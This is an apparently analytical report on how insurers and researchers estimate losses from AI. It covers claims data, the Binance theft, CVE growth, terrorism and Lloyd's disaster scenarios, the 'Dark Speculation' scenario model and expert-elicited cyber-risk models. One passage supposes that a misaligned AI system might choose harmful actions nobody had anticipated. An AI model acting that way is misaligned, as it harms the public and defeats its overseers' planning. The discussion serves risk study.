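The nuclear record has severe events in it, but an analyst must decide what corresponds to a reactor. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is 0.00015 accidents per reactor-year. If an AI developer is like a reactor and there are five of them, the rate for the industry is 0.00075 a year, and a trillion-dollar event contributes $750 million to the expected annual loss. If each deployed model is like a reactor and there are 1,000, the contribution is $150 billion. The accident record is identical in both calculations, and nothing in it favors either unit. (None of the three accidents cost anything like a trillion dollars either.)

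Pandemics have been more frequent, with four of influenza and one of COVID-19 since 1900. That is about 0.04 a year, which would give the trillion-dollar event an expected loss of $40 billion a year. But the frequency of natural outbreaks depends on animals, travel and farming, which have little to do with whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. The severity carries over much better, because a pathogen released with AI's help would fill hospitals and close businesses much as COVID-19 did in 2020.

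Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) make a similar point: whether the AI risk is a bioweapon or a huge cyberattack, the damage will resemble that of events insurers already consider in scenarios without AI. They see the lack of historical data as the core challenge of insuring AI, and note that terrorism posed the same problem in the early 2000s. Because the damage will be similar, an analyst can take the cost of an event from one class and its frequency from elsewhere. This is probably the most defensible use of these classes, but it doesn't supply the frequency, which is harder to estimate.

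Liability records can mislead even when used only to estimate the severity of losses. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, Union Carbide settled for $470 million, but that figure measures what the company paid, not what the victims lost. Claims can also arrive late. Manufacturers sold asbestos for decades before most of the claims arrived, so an actuary who looked only at the early claims would have judged it safe. Four years with few AI claims could be misleading for the same reason.

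### What incident and claims records hold

Insurers have started to sort claims for smaller AI losses. Allianz Commercial, the Allianz group's business insurer, published a report on them in November 2026. According to the press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the company is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. It thinks such cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in its current claims data, even though businesses ranked AI second in its 2026 survey of their worries, up from tenth a year earlier.

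Allianz attributes much of this gap to how claims are labelled. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims, and that many AI losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so a company may not know that AI contributed to a loss. Chubb's *Risk Management* likewise describes AI as multiplying existing kinds of claim more than creating new ones. The trade journalist Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, expects existing products to absorb a few large AI losses before AI becomes a separate class of insurance.

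The new Allianz framework has four categories of AI loss. In a direct AI loss, the system's own output or action causes the harm, as when a driver-assist system allegedly failed to detect a vehicle in a truck's blind spot. An AI-related loss arises from the business around the technology, and the main example is lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI. In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI, as they did in 2024 when a deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million. An AI-dependency loss has another cause but grows because the company relied on AI. For example, when a cyber-related outage took down a large retailer's supply-chain platform, its warehouses went back to paper and it lost the AI forecasting and inventory tools it had come to depend on.

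The total can change by orders of magnitude depending on how many of these categories an analyst counts. The FBI put Americans' 2025 losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million. A definition limited to direct losses would exclude almost all of that amount.

An insurer still pays a mislabeled loss, but the mislabeling makes future losses harder to forecast. Suppose half the customers in Gen Re's cyber book use AI agents and have a claim rate of 3%, while the other half do not and have a rate of 1%. The insurer sees an overall rate of 2%, which is the same 200 claims a year as before. If the second half then adopts agents, claims rise to 300 and the expected cost goes from $50 million to $75 million. The insurer could not have foreseen this increase from its data, because the data never separated the two groups.

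Allianz calls confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". It gives convincing reasons why losses are undercounted, but the published accounts contain no estimate of how much is missing, and an insurer benefits commercially when customers believe the exposure is large. AI's effect is also hard to isolate. Allianz says in its press release that an AI-enhanced ransomware attack can cost 1,000 times more if it reaches data theft and encryption than if the victim contains it early. It had already given the same ratio for ransomware in general in 2025, so the figure is no evidence that AI makes the attacks costlier.

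Incident databases cover a wider range of harms than claims do. MIT's AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The number of lawsuits has grown too. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by mid-2026.

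An actuary would want to divide these counts by the amount of AI in use. Incidents rose by about 150% in two years. If use tripled in that time, the rate per use fell by about a sixth, and if use only doubled, the rate rose by about a quarter. The counts also include both a fabricated legal citation and a fatal crash, so an actuary could not derive a severity distribution from them without separately valuing each incident.

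### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An analyst compiling a history of AI losses has to decide whether to include the theft.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarizes Binance's account of an operation that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and later used a third engineer's computer to take the money. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told the newspaper that the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools on October 20 to help reach two more engineers' machines. He considers that the only new part of the attack. The other steps were the fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials, a poisoned tool for installing software and an overly broad permission,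 and he said "none of it required a model".

Eric Schiffer, a cybersecurity commentator, had earlier read the theft the opposite way, as the sign of a coming wave of AI attacks (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). His view was reported on October 30, and Binance did not publish its findings until November 3. Segal therefore had better evidence about this case, but Schiffer was mostly forecasting other attacks, and his forecast could be right even if AI's role at Binance was small.

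The analyst needs to know whether the theft would have failed without the AI tool. The public accounts don't show this, since the attackers might have found another way to reach the engineers' machines. Allianz's categories don't resolve the question either. The theft could count as AI-accelerated, because an AI tool assisted a crime, or as an ordinary cyber loss in which AI was incidental.

Whether to count Binance is a judgment about one tool on one day, but it can change an estimate severalfold. If the analyst has a file of 100 AI losses that average $10 million, adding Binance raises the average roughly sevenfold, to about $72 million. Suppose instead that the analyst wants the annual rate of AI-assisted thefts above $1 billion, finds no other case in four years, and uses the prior (0.5, 0). Including Binance then triples the estimate, from 0.125 a year to 0.375.

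Segal also pointed out that such losses may surface late, because an employee who suspects that a fake interview infected a work laptop can't report it without admitting to job hunting.

### When the process changes

Even a complete and correctly labeled loss history would describe past systems, and AI is changing how losses arise. Software flaws illustrate this well because people count them continuously. A public catalog gives each disclosed flaw a number, known as a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Another tally had 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

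Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* covered a forecast of the year's CVE count. With seven weeks of the year left, the actual count was already 50% higher than the forecast. A forecaster who relied on trends would have missed this increase.

Doubling the expected losses as well would be a mistake. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to discover, which is almost the same share. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, attributes part of the increase to organizations clearing backlogs and to closer scrutiny of open-source projects. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the counts down by reporting organization, which helps an analyst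 separate a change in reporting from a change in the software.

However, if the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws would be exploited, compared with about 670 for 2025. Other measures show smaller increases. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, an annualized increase of about two-thirds. The Next Web reports almost no increase, with about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, against 194 in 2025.

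These measures use different definitions and time windows, so they can all be accurate. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The flaws published this autumn have been public for less than 80 days, so the 1.4% figure may rise as they age. An actuary who used these series to adjust a cyber premium could justify increasing the frequency estimate by anywhere from about 3% to 100%, and none of the series measures losses in dollars.

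The loose bound on catastrophes from four quiet years assumed a steady rate, so it is even weaker if the rate is changing. If the rate doubles every year as systems become more capable and more widely used, the expected number of events over the first four years is 15 times the first year's rate. The absence of events limits that total to about 3, so the first year's rate could have been as high as 0.2, and the fifth year's could be as high as 3.2. The rate could equally be falling, if safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, and we can't tell which from a record with no events.

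### Gen Re's objection and the Bayesian reply

In August 2026 Gen Re argued that insurers should not rely on a price for the largest AI and cyber events, because a pricing model "returns a figure regardless" when there is no record to support one. The formula behind the Gamma table above, for example, produces an answer for any a and b.

Gen Re would instead control the exposure through the policy wording. If each policy has a sub-limit (a lower cap for one kind of loss) of $100,000 for losses from a shared software source, the most that the poisoned coding assistant could cost the insurer falls from $8 billion to $400 million, or about 267% of a year's premium. If the source reached all 10,000 customers, the maximum would be $1 billion. The calculation uses only customer counts, policy limits and premiums, and the maximum holds however likely the loss is.

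A Bayesian would reply that the insurer has still made a bet. Its cyber policies leave $100 million of premium a year after ordinary claims. Ignoring expenses, the insurer breaks even on a $400 million event if the event's annual probability is 25%. An insurer that sells at that price and wants to make money is acting as if the probability is lower. Without the sub-limit, the break-even probability is 1.25%. The insurer makes this judgment whether or not it names a number, and naming one at least allows a colleague to object.

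The reply is correct about the arithmetic but claims too much if it means that every decision reveals a single probability. Selling the policy shows only that the insurer's probability is below 25%. Ellsberg also found that some choices fit no single probability. Many people would rather draw from an urn that is half amber and half blue than from one whose mixture is unknown, whichever color wins. For a single probability to explain this, they would have to think amber and blue were each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, but the two must add up to 100%. Underwriters show the same preference when they charge extra because the probability of a loss is unclear. A strict Bayesian calls this a mistake, but an insurer that could go bankrupt has reason to be cautious about a probability it cannot check.

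The two positions are closer than they look. The probability still matters with the sub-limit, but the insurer needs to know less about it. It takes much less evidence to believe that a poisoned model is less than 25% likely this year than to believe it is less than 1.25% likely.

No policy wording caps the public's losses, so the break-even calculation matters more for a government, or for a board that counts harm to everyone. For the public, the $30 million safeguard that eliminates the trillion-dollar event is worth buying if the event's annual probability exceeds 0.003%. All four priors in the table give a higher probability, although they differ by a factor of up to 2,500. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year has a break-even probability of 1%, so it is worth buying only under the two priors with b = 0.

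## Loss estimates from written scenarios

An insurer can work out what a specific cloud outage would cost it without knowing how likely such an outage is, if someone describes the outage in enough detail. Governments and insurance markets therefore write hypothetical disaster scenarios and ask each insurer to calculate its own loss.

The U.S. Treasury uses written scenarios to estimate losses from terrorism. Under a program that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it reimburses insurers for part of their losses from a large attack, so it needs to know how much it could owe. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it writes a new scenario every year. In the scenario in the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists attack a cluster of data centers in Virginia and simultaneously disable a large cloud provider with malware.

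The Treasury specifies the date, time and place of the attack, and the percentage of property destroyed in each of three zones around the site. The provider restores a quarter of its services after 18 hours, and the other quarters after 36 hours, three days and seven days. Of the insured workers inside the zones, 40% die, and set percentages of the others suffer permanent or temporary disabilities. The Treasury also assumes that the government quickly certifies the attack as terrorism and that policy exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply, though these legal questions could take years to resolve in reality. Insurers leave out ransom payments, lawsuits and regulatory fines.

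The insurer can then calculate the loss from its own records. Suppose 4,000 customers in Gen Re's hypothetical cyber book depend on the provider, and each loses $100,000 a day while its services are down. On the Treasury's timetable, the average customer is offline for 73.5 hours. If a quarter of them have working backups and each policy excludes the first 12 hours, the insurer pays 3,000 customers for 61.5 hours each, or about $769 million. If the repairs took twice as long, it would pay about $1.7 billion.

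The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is, so a completed form doesn't show how much the $769 million loss adds to the insurer's expected annual loss. It would add $7.7 million if the attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, and $77,000 if the chance were 0.01%.

The Treasury tells each insurer to assume that the disabled provider is the one whose outage would cost it the most. This is sensible for testing one company, but it complicates adding up the insurers' answers. If half the industry picks one provider and half picks another, the total combines losses from two outages that the scenario treats as one.

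The exercise is better at showing which insurers would bear the losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes an earlier San Francisco scenario with two versions, a conventional attack and an unconventional one. Large commercial insurers lost more in the conventional attack, while captive insurers, which companies set up to cover their own risks, lost more in the unconventional one. This is probably because many commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses, which captives more often cover. An AI scenario could similarly show which insurers still cover AI losses that others have excluded.

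Insured losses may be a small part of the damage. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that insurance covers about 1% of the economic losses from cyber events. The insurers reporting to the Treasury had $1.9 trillion of cyber limits outstanding, compared with $159 trillion of property limits.

### Scenarios at Lloyd's

At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, scenarios also limit how much risk a syndicate may take. Lloyd's uses a mandatory set of scenarios to test both individual syndicates and the market as a whole, according to its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*. Every syndicate reports its estimated loss from these compulsory events, to which most of the market would be exposed. Each syndicate also reports on two events it devises itself, Alternative A and Alternative B, so the exercise can include a danger that Lloyd's has not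 thought of.

Lloyd's 2026 rules generally require a syndicate's loss in any one of these scenarios, as a share of its capital plus forecast profit, to stay below 80% before reinsurance and 30% after. A syndicate whose capital and forecast profit total $500 million could therefore lose at most $400 million before reinsurance and $150 million after. Syndicates with their own capital models are exempt from these caps for the two events they devise themselves.

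Like Gen Re's sub-limit, the caps don't require an estimate of the disaster's probability. But they depend on someone having written a scenario for the relevant disaster, so a syndicate could pass every compulsory test and still fail in an event that nobody had listed.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the businesses that underwrite at Lloyd's, has compiled a list of 65 AI loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance. Six of the scenarios are marked as removed. In a medical malpractice scenario, software misses a disease on a scan. In an energy scenario, a utility's AI fails to spot vegetation near a power line, causing fires. Others include a biased hiring system, a satellite collision that AI-assisted software fails to prevent, and a chatbot conversation that ends in self-harm. The association also warns that courts may award much higher damages for an AI's error than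 for a human's.

These are one-line descriptions with no place, date, scale or dollar amount, so they aren't enough to calculate a loss. The damage from the power-line fire, for example, could range from one shed to a whole city. An underwriter can still use the list to find policies that would pay for an AI failure even though they don't mention AI. Allianz found such losses filed under other headings, so this is a real problem.

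Two of the six removed entries concerned aggregation, the combined effect on a reinsurer of many of the listed casualty or property losses. Insurers find it hardest to survive accidents that happen to thousands of customers together, but most of the list describes single accidents. One remaining entry, a systemic failure of automated vehicles, involves many losses at once.

Dollar totals for AI scenarios are scarce. Gen Re's $8 billion for the poisoned coding assistant is a maximum for an invented insurer, not a forecast or an estimate for the industry. Lloyd's gave a qualitative view in *Generative AI* (2024), expecting a modest increase in the risk of manageable cyber catastrophes and a faster increase in smaller attacks. It also warned that AI providers could become single points of failure, with losses that might differ from those of today's outages. Lloyd's left out the risks of autonomous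 systems because there was so little information about them, even qualitative information. That was reasonable in March 2024, but those risks are now among the main things a frontier AI scenario needs to cover.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to add the missing probability, using the Treasury's exercise as their model. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

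The model divides catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined. An event moves from unimagined to imagined when someone writes a scenario for it, and to observed if it later happens. Events never move back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets a written scenario.

In each round, an agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or a government office, writes one detailed narrative of a possible event. A separate community of underwriters then estimates the event's probability over a given period and its cost. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have occurred. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the narrative, and begins another round.

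A narrative in this scheme is a chain of events, each leading to the next through an action by a person, a machine or nature. It should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In the paper's example, an attacker uses AI to plan a chemical attack on public transport. Monitoring requests to the AI system could alert the authorities before the attacker reaches a laboratory. A developer could learn from this which safeguard to consider, even if it distrusted all the underwriters' numbers.

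Carpenter and colleagues call the combined result the process-knowable risk estimate. Leaving aside small, continuous changes in risk, it is the expected annual loss from every category that people have observed or imagined:

estimate = sum of (frequency × mean severity) over all those categories

The three-event example shows how the rounds change it. Suppose the costly error and the billion-dollar incident have been observed, and everything else has to come from scenarios. The numbers are again invented.

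| Round | What the agency writes | Underwriters' frequency | Underwriters' severity | Estimate after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | | | $11 million |
| 1 | The trillion-dollar catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $111 million |
| 2 | A larger catastrophe | 0.001% | $10 trillion | $211 million |
| 3 | A failure at a major AI provider | 1% | $50 billion | $711 million |
| 4 | A second version of the provider failure | 0.6% | $50 billion | $611 million |

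The estimate falls in round 4 because the agency returns to a category it already had. Averaging the two frequencies gives 0.8%, which lowers that category's contribution from $500 million to $400 million.

### What an analyst without scenarios misses

Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who has no such process and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average the analyst counts a fraction π of the expected loss, so the bias for one category is

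bias = (π − 1) × frequency × mean severity

The underwriters first estimated that the provider failure had a frequency of 0.01 a year and a mean severity of $50 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.2 counts $100 million of that and understates the loss by $400 million a year. Over several categories, the total understatement is the sum of these shortfalls.

The analyst also underestimates how much the yearly loss can vary. If every failure costs exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss (a common measure of spread) is $5 billion, but with π = 0.2 the analyst estimates it at about $2.2 billion. An insurer that relied on this estimate could set its premium too low and hold too little capital.

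Nobody has measured π for frontier AI, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect it is small. A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gives some support. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a category for "all other problems", and asked how often each was to blame. Some people saw a version with several causes missing. They should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to about 47%, but they raised it only to 14%, reassigning roughly a sixth of the missing share.

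An analyst may improve without a formal process, by reading the news or talking to colleagues, so the paper lets π rise over time. If π rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the shortfall would shrink from $400 million to $100 million, which means written scenarios help most at the beginning.

The "bias" in this formula is the analyst's distance from the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the provider failure really has a frequency of 0.1%, a tenth of what the underwriters thought, the true expected loss is $50 million a year. The inattentive analyst's estimate of $100 million is then too high by $50 million, while the underwriters' estimate of $500 million is too high by $450 million. Careful speculation improves the estimate only if it produces reasonably good probabilities.

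### Errors, overlaps and a total that keeps rising

The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about severity average out to zero, so they make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. This is plausible if the errors are independent. If 20 underwriters each have a typical error of $20 billion, their average has a typical error of about $4.5 billion. But underwriters who read the same narrative share its assumptions. If services return in a week in the narrative but would really take a month, all 20 estimates will be too low, and adding a hundred more underwriters would not correct this. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality without an actual catastrophe.

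Multiplying frequency by mean severity also requires the mean to be finite. Some distributions have tails so heavy that the average loss keeps growing as more losses occur. The estimate is then infinite, and a board can't use it to choose between safeguards. A private insurer can avoid this problem because its policies have limits, but the public has no such limit on its losses.

Adding the expected losses from overlapping scenarios counts some losses twice. Suppose one scenario describes a cyberattack that disables an AI provider and another describes any long outage at the same provider. The second includes the first. If underwriters give each an annual frequency of 1% and a severity of $50 billion, adding them gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the correct figure is $500 million. Expected losses from scenarios that don't overlap can be added even if the scenarios are statistically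 dependent.

The more detailed scenarios are, the harder it is to judge whether they overlap. An attack at a given address at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday has a probability close to zero. An underwriter can usefully estimate the probability of similar attacks, but someone must decide which attacks count as similar, which is the reference class problem again. If the class is narrow, the agency needs thousands of narratives to cover the risk, and if it is broad, many narratives describe the same kind of attack.

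Adding a new category can raise the total estimate but never lower it, because frequencies and losses can't be negative. Suppose an agency writes 10,000 scenarios, each costing $50 billion, and underwriters give each one a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year. Together the scenarios add $500 million a year to the estimate. At one in a hundred million they would add only $5 million, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart by reading a scenario. The estimate could therefore rise for years because the agency kept writing scenarios, even if the world became no more dangerous.

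Carpenter and colleagues' equation for total risk includes a term for events nobody has imagined. When someone imagines one, its loss moves out of that term and the total stays the same. An insurer that already charges for unlisted events could therefore reduce that charge as the list gets longer, but it is hard to know how large the charge should have been initially. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that people who speculate professionally may become overconfident and assume that little remains unimagined.

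The paper acknowledges several other problems. The model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but one may trigger another. Writers may favor dramatic events or the ones they understand best. A misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that nobody had written about. Publishing a detailed scenario could also help an attacker. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios private, but outsiders would then be less able to check them.

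### Overanxious estimates

A frightening narrative could also lead to a bad decision. Carpenter and colleagues define a red-line event as one whose expected loss would make a regulator prohibit or delay a technology, and ask what happens if the estimate of that loss is far too high.

Suppose the regulator's threshold is $1 billion a year and the running estimate is $500 million. The regulator then writes a scenario in which AI causes $10 trillion of damage. The scenario adds $1 billion to the estimate, pushing it above the threshold, if the underwriters give it a one in 10,000 chance, but only $10 million if they give it a one in a million chance.

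The paper concedes that speculation can do harm when underwriters are as anxious as the scenario writers. In that case, an analyst who ignored the scenario would have avoided a false alarm. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset an extreme one.

The more hopeful case has anxious writers and calm underwriters. Because the underwriters did not invent the story, they are free to call it very improbable, and the authors regard this separation as critical. But they reach the result by assuming that the underwriters lower their frequency estimate as the exaggeration grows. They do not derive this from evidence about how underwriters behave. (The printed condition for an improvement also requires a negative quantity to exceed a positive one. It makes sense only if the authors meant the size of the adjustment.)

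*Dark Speculation* presents a formal model, and Carpenter and colleagues did not run the procedure with real underwriters. They say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it. The Treasury's data call provides only partial experience with the procedure, because it has insurers estimate losses but not probabilities.

### The effect of vivid detail

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the detailed version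 and 0.14% for the plain one.

The invasion was a reason for the break, and people believe a story more easily when it includes a reason. Insurance buyers make the same mistake. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered an average of about $14 for flight insurance covering death from terrorism, and about $12 for insurance covering death from any cause, including terrorism.

The forecasters gave the detailed version more than three times the probability of the plain one. If detail inflated the estimated frequency of the provider failure by the same factor, from 1% to about 3.4%, its expected loss would rise from $500 million to about $1.7 billion a year. That error of about $1.2 billion would be three times the $400 million that the inattentive analyst missed.

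*Dark Speculation* does not model this effect. In its formulas, a more detailed narrative costs more to write and reduces the random error in underwriters' loss estimates, but it never makes them think the event more likely. The paper's defence would presumably be that the underwriters are independent and experienced, and can discount a good story. Independence should help somewhat, because a person who has spent weeks writing a catastrophe scenario is probably a poor judge of its likelihood, and an underwriter who must price many different scenarios has reason to compare them.

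Having independent forecasters estimate a scenario's probability is unlikely to prevent added detail from inflating the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had professional experience and had not written the scenario, but the added detail still raised their estimates.

A better remedy would be to divide the underwriters' work as well. Underwriters need detail to estimate severity, because they can't price an outage without knowing how long it lasts, but detail does more harm than good when they estimate frequency. The agency could give one group the full narrative and ask only for the loss, then ask a second group, which hasn't seen the narrative, how often any failure of that broad kind occurs. The second group's answer would be an upper limit on the probability of the detailed scenario. It would still be a judgment about something that has never happened, but the quality of the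 writing could not affect it.

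## Risk models filled in by experts

A security expert may have a fair idea of how many gangs carry out one kind of cyberattack, how often they try, how often they succeed and what a victim spends to recover, even though nobody can say offhand what those attacks will cost the world next year. Nuclear engineers have worked from such partial estimates for decades, calculating the risk of reactor accidents by dividing the path to harm into steps, estimating each step and multiplying the results.

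Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI. They work at SaferAI, a research non-profit. For harm that people cause deliberately, their equation is

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to cyberattacks, including ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. In one scenario without AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year against small and medium-sized companies. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $800,000. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

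The equation still multiplies frequency by severity, but it separates the ways AI could raise the frequency. AI might attract new attackers, let existing attackers try more often, or make each attempt more likely to succeed.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage. An attacker might have to get into a network, spread through it and lock its files. Experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the earlier ones did. If the attacker can try two independent routes at one stage, with chances of 30% and 50%, the stage fails only when both routes fail, so it succeeds 65% of the time.

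### Six steps from a scenario to an annual loss

The analyst first chooses scenarios. In the methodology paper's example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattacks, and the analyst keeps a few that are plausible, common or likely to benefit from AI.

The second step is to write out the chain of events for each scenario. Shorter stages are easier to estimate, but two experts may picture different attacks. Multiplying their answers can then produce an estimate for an attack that nobody would carry out.

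In the third step, analysts use police data, industry surveys and past cases to estimate a baseline, which is the annual loss if attackers had no useful AI. The $102 million is one such baseline. The cyber study checks it against the ransoms that gangs are known to collect. Its 10 gangs have about 100 members in total and would take in about $20 million a year. The study assumes that about 3,000 people are in the business, which scales the figure up to $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers by slipping three false probabilities into a list of twelve, and he objected to all three.

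The fourth step is to pick a measurable sign of what an AI system can do, since nobody has good data on how much AI helps criminals. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 vulnerabilities from real software.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the equation using about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and estimate what a given factor would be if attackers had that system. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two limits.

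The last step is a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Many thousands of runs produce a distribution of annual losses.

This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, but not how much losses in individual years vary around it. If the experts knew every factor exactly, the simulation would return a single number, even though actual losses would still vary from year to year. An insurer therefore cannot read a 1-in-200 loss from it. The methodology paper also warns that the three-point estimates probably understate the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modeling the tail separately.

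### What a benchmark score implies about crime

The fifth step requires the most from the experts, and the group had tried it earlier on a single stage of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on the chance that a criminal gang succeeds in creating and deploying malware. The organizers gave 25% as the chance without AI and showed the experts five Cybench tasks, from easiest to hardest. Seven experts finished, and the paper excludes two who had misread the question.

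The estimates rose to 30% to 35% for the AI models of the time, and to 40% to 65% for AI that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the equation changed, the second increase would multiply the expected annual loss by 1.6 to 2.6.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the tasks showed. One group reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The other thought competition tasks were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

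Discussion did not settle the disagreement. On the fourth task, three experts in the first group started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in the second group started at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. Members of each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their answer each time.

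### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

The full study has nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts completed two rounds of a modified Delphi study, in which people estimate separately, see each other's figures and reasons, and then estimate again. The experts also had a facilitated discussion between the rounds.

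The nine experts gave estimates for only one of the nine risk models, the ransomware scenario above. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, that scenario alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security professionals. They also ran this simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, with these results for the total annual loss.

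| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks in the study | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure can't be compared with the $102 million baseline, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is probably several times higher. After a year of rapid progress in AI, the second row is probably more relevant.

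In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss. It lowered the loss in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also found that the loss fell partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

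Narrowing a range can lower the average even if the best guess doesn't change. Suppose an expert estimates that an attack would most likely cost $1 million, with a low of $100,000 and a high of $10 million. The PERT formula gives a mean loss of $2.35 million. If the expert becomes more confident and narrows the range to between $500,000 and $2 million, the mean loss falls by more than half, to about $1.08 million.

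The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think the results are better suited to comparing risks. Even comparisons need some care, because AI appeared to help the victims in two of the models.

### Simulated experts against human ones

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to raise total losses by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. As one would hope, the human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

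The humans also had lapses. One apparently ignored the baseline for a factor and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

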